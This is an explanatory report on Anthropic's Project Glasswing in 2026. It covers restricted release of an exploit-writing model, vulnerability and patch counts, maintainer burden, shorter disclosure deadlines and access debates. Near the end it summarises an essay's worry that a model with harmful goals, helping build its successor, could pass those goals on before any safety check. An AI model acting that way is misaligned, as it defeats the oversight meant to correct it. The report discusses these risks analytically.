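Open models also limit how long a filter on a closed model is useful. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. If that gap holds, Fable 5's filters will keep its most dangerous abilities from the public for less than a year, because by then people will be able to download a comparable model without filters.

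## Project Glasswing, 2026: finding software flaws before attackers have the same models

A filter on a hosted model protects people only until attackers can get an unfiltered model that is about as capable. With Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to get software repaired before then. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model unusually good at finding software security flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 9 June the public got Fable 5, a model of the same class with filters.

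### One model that finds flaws and writes attacks

Finding a flaw is a classification task because the model reads existing code and identifies what is unsafe, much as a spam filter labels email. Writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, is a generation task. Mythos Preview does both, so Anthropic could not release one ability and hold back the other. Instead, it used Glasswing to give defenders access to the model first, an approach similar to releasing classifiers before generators.

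A model that could only find flaws would still have been risky to release, because attackers could also use a list of unrepaired flaws. It might also have been less reliable at finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes Mythos Preview's low number of false positives partly to its skill at writing exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real.

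### How far ahead was it?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and also called Mythos Preview a step up, especially in simulated attacks with many stages (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

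The advantage in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI found that recorded serious flaws across 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners also had a large new budget for searching, and a bigger search finds more flaws with any model. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

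The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

The restriction therefore mainly withheld the ability to attack. Both attackers and defenders outside the project could already find many flaws with public models.

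### What the two months bought

Anthropic used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes running totals on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, copies the figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

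| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers had patched 421 flaws by early September. If they worked at a steady pace from May to September, they had fixed about 150 when Fable 5 came out, so most of the open-source repairs so far came after the head start ended. The later totals also include flaws found by other Claude models.

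In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, almost three times as many as all the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard had fixed by then. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release.

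Nobody has published a total for the partners' repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own products, the fix does not appear on the dashboard. These repairs may be the project's largest benefit, but outsiders can't measure them.

### Did maintainers fix 217 flaws or 629?

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, has repeatedly checked Anthropic's figures. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave its November count of 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers.

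Cornelißen compared this count with the dashboard. The 217 are flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings. The dashboard's 629 includes those and another 412 for which maintainers have released a patch. Some of VulnCheck's 4,866 therefore appear to have patches too.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over about the same period. The dashboard is the better guide to repairs, but even by its count, seven in eight reported flaws have no known patch.

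Other people seem to have found some of the flaws first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also counted 1,670 duplicates and took them as a sign of this. They are weaker evidence, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

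### Why repair was slower than finding

Several steps, most of them done by people, come between finding a possible flaw and making users safer:

1. A security firm reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
2. Someone checks that no fix exists and writes a report for the maintainer.
3. The maintainer confirms the flaw, then designs and releases a patch. In May this took two weeks on average for a serious flaw.
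4. Users install the patch. The dashboard does not measure this step.

The first step alone has a large backlog. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported on 8 October that the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months and reviewed about 6,000. At that pace, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years. Less than four weeks later, the company had found about 9,000 more.

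Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the usual check by an outside firm, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for every report. This left the maintainers to check those reports themselves, and several had already asked the company to slow down.

These reports can create work for maintainers without revealing a security flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers had published 34 reports from Anthropic by November. They had rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

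Anthropic, by contrast, reports that 94.2% of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real. Both results can be true, because the firms had reviewed only 17% of all findings, and Anthropic counts a bug as real even if the maintainer does not think it worth fixing. Curl is also so well tested that few flaws remain, which raises the share of false alarms.

The model also overstated how serious the flaws were. Garrity reported that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Inflated ratings make it harder for overworked volunteers to decide what to fix first.

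Repair goes much faster when an organization fixes its own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool called Claude Security, organizations used it with the weaker public model Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than 20 times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard at the time. Some of those flaws may have been easier or less important, but the difference suggests that having staff ready to make repairs mattered more than having the best model. Some large companies also changed their routines. Oracle moved from quarterly to monthly patches, according to The Next Web.

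### Less time to keep a flaw secret

People who find a software flaw usually give its maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. This custom is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says this no longer holds, because if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. For flaws it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days before publishing serious ones and 45 days before publishing others. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

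A thirty-day deadline may be less generous than the two-week average for patching a serious flaw suggests. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, and most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still open. Shorter deadlines will push maintainers to act sooner, but will expose users to attack if they rely on projects whose maintainers can't. Anthropic says it will include a suggested patch where possible and agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending them many reports.

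### Recorded and exploited flaws

VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws between January and 9 November 2026. It could attribute only 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic.

VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442 flaws, and presents this as a reason to doubt that the flaws were dangerous. But we would also expect a low count if maintainers had fixed many of the flaws before attackers learned about them, so the count alone can't show which explanation is right.

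### Who gets access?

OpenAI had let anyone use GPT-5.3-Codex, although it rerouted some suspicious security requests from users who had not verified their identity. Anthropic instead limited Mythos Preview to organizations it chose.

Skeptics of Anthropic's caution noted that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. This is some evidence that tighter restrictions were unnecessary for a model at that level, but Mythos Preview was considerably better at writing exploits.

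Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In October 2026 it merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Experts still considered fixing the flaws the main bottleneck, as Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Limiting access to selected organizations left out smaller defenders. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the American think tank IAPS, describes access as limited to a few major technology companies. Anthropic admitted more organizations in early June (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026), but by then the public release of Fable 5 was only days away.

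The exclusion did less harm to organizations that use common software. A hospital that runs Windows benefits when Microsoft fixes a flaw, even if the hospital never had access to the model. Hospitals that relied on custom software from a small local company got little help.

The private repair of DNA screening also went through a few suppliers, but it involved only one weakness in four tools. Anthropic has reported thousands of different flaws to 680 projects.

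### Can outsiders check the claims?

Restricted access also made it harder to tell whether the model justified the restriction. Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it.

Anthropic has responded by publishing a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document. It doesn't reveal the document, but even a small change to the text would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details of a flaw, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed the finding since publishing the hash. This doesn't show that the flaw was serious, or even real, so it only partly meets Schneier's objection.

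Outsiders also had little basis for judging when the delay should end. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model publicly, and 18 days later it released Fable 5.

### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, argues that holding a model back from the public can make people less safe if the developer keeps using it. According to the essay, Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, 15 weeks before Fable 5 came out.

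The essay's main concern is AI that helps build its own successor. If a model with harmful goals does that work, it may pass those goals on, and a safety check before the successor's public release may come too late. The same applies to a model that serves only a few people at the company. A long gap between internal and public models also concentrates power in the company, leaves everyone else less able to understand what AI can do, and leaves fewer defenders with good tools. Giving access to selected partners, as Glasswing did, would miss most of the benefits of a public release.

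The essay also acknowledges that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Public release also helps rival companies speed up their own AI research, which may be its biggest drawback. The essay tentatively recommends delaying public release only when the developer also slows development and internal use.

Glasswing was mainly meant to prevent short-term misuse, where the essay's case against delay is weakest. The larger dispute is over how long to delay, because the harms of delay grow while repairs continue slowly. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until November and maintainers had worked at the same pace, the maintainers would have patched about 630 open-source flaws before its release instead of about 150. But nearly 4,500 reported flaws would still have had no known patch, and Anthropic's staff and partners would have had exclusive access to the model for almost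 five more months.
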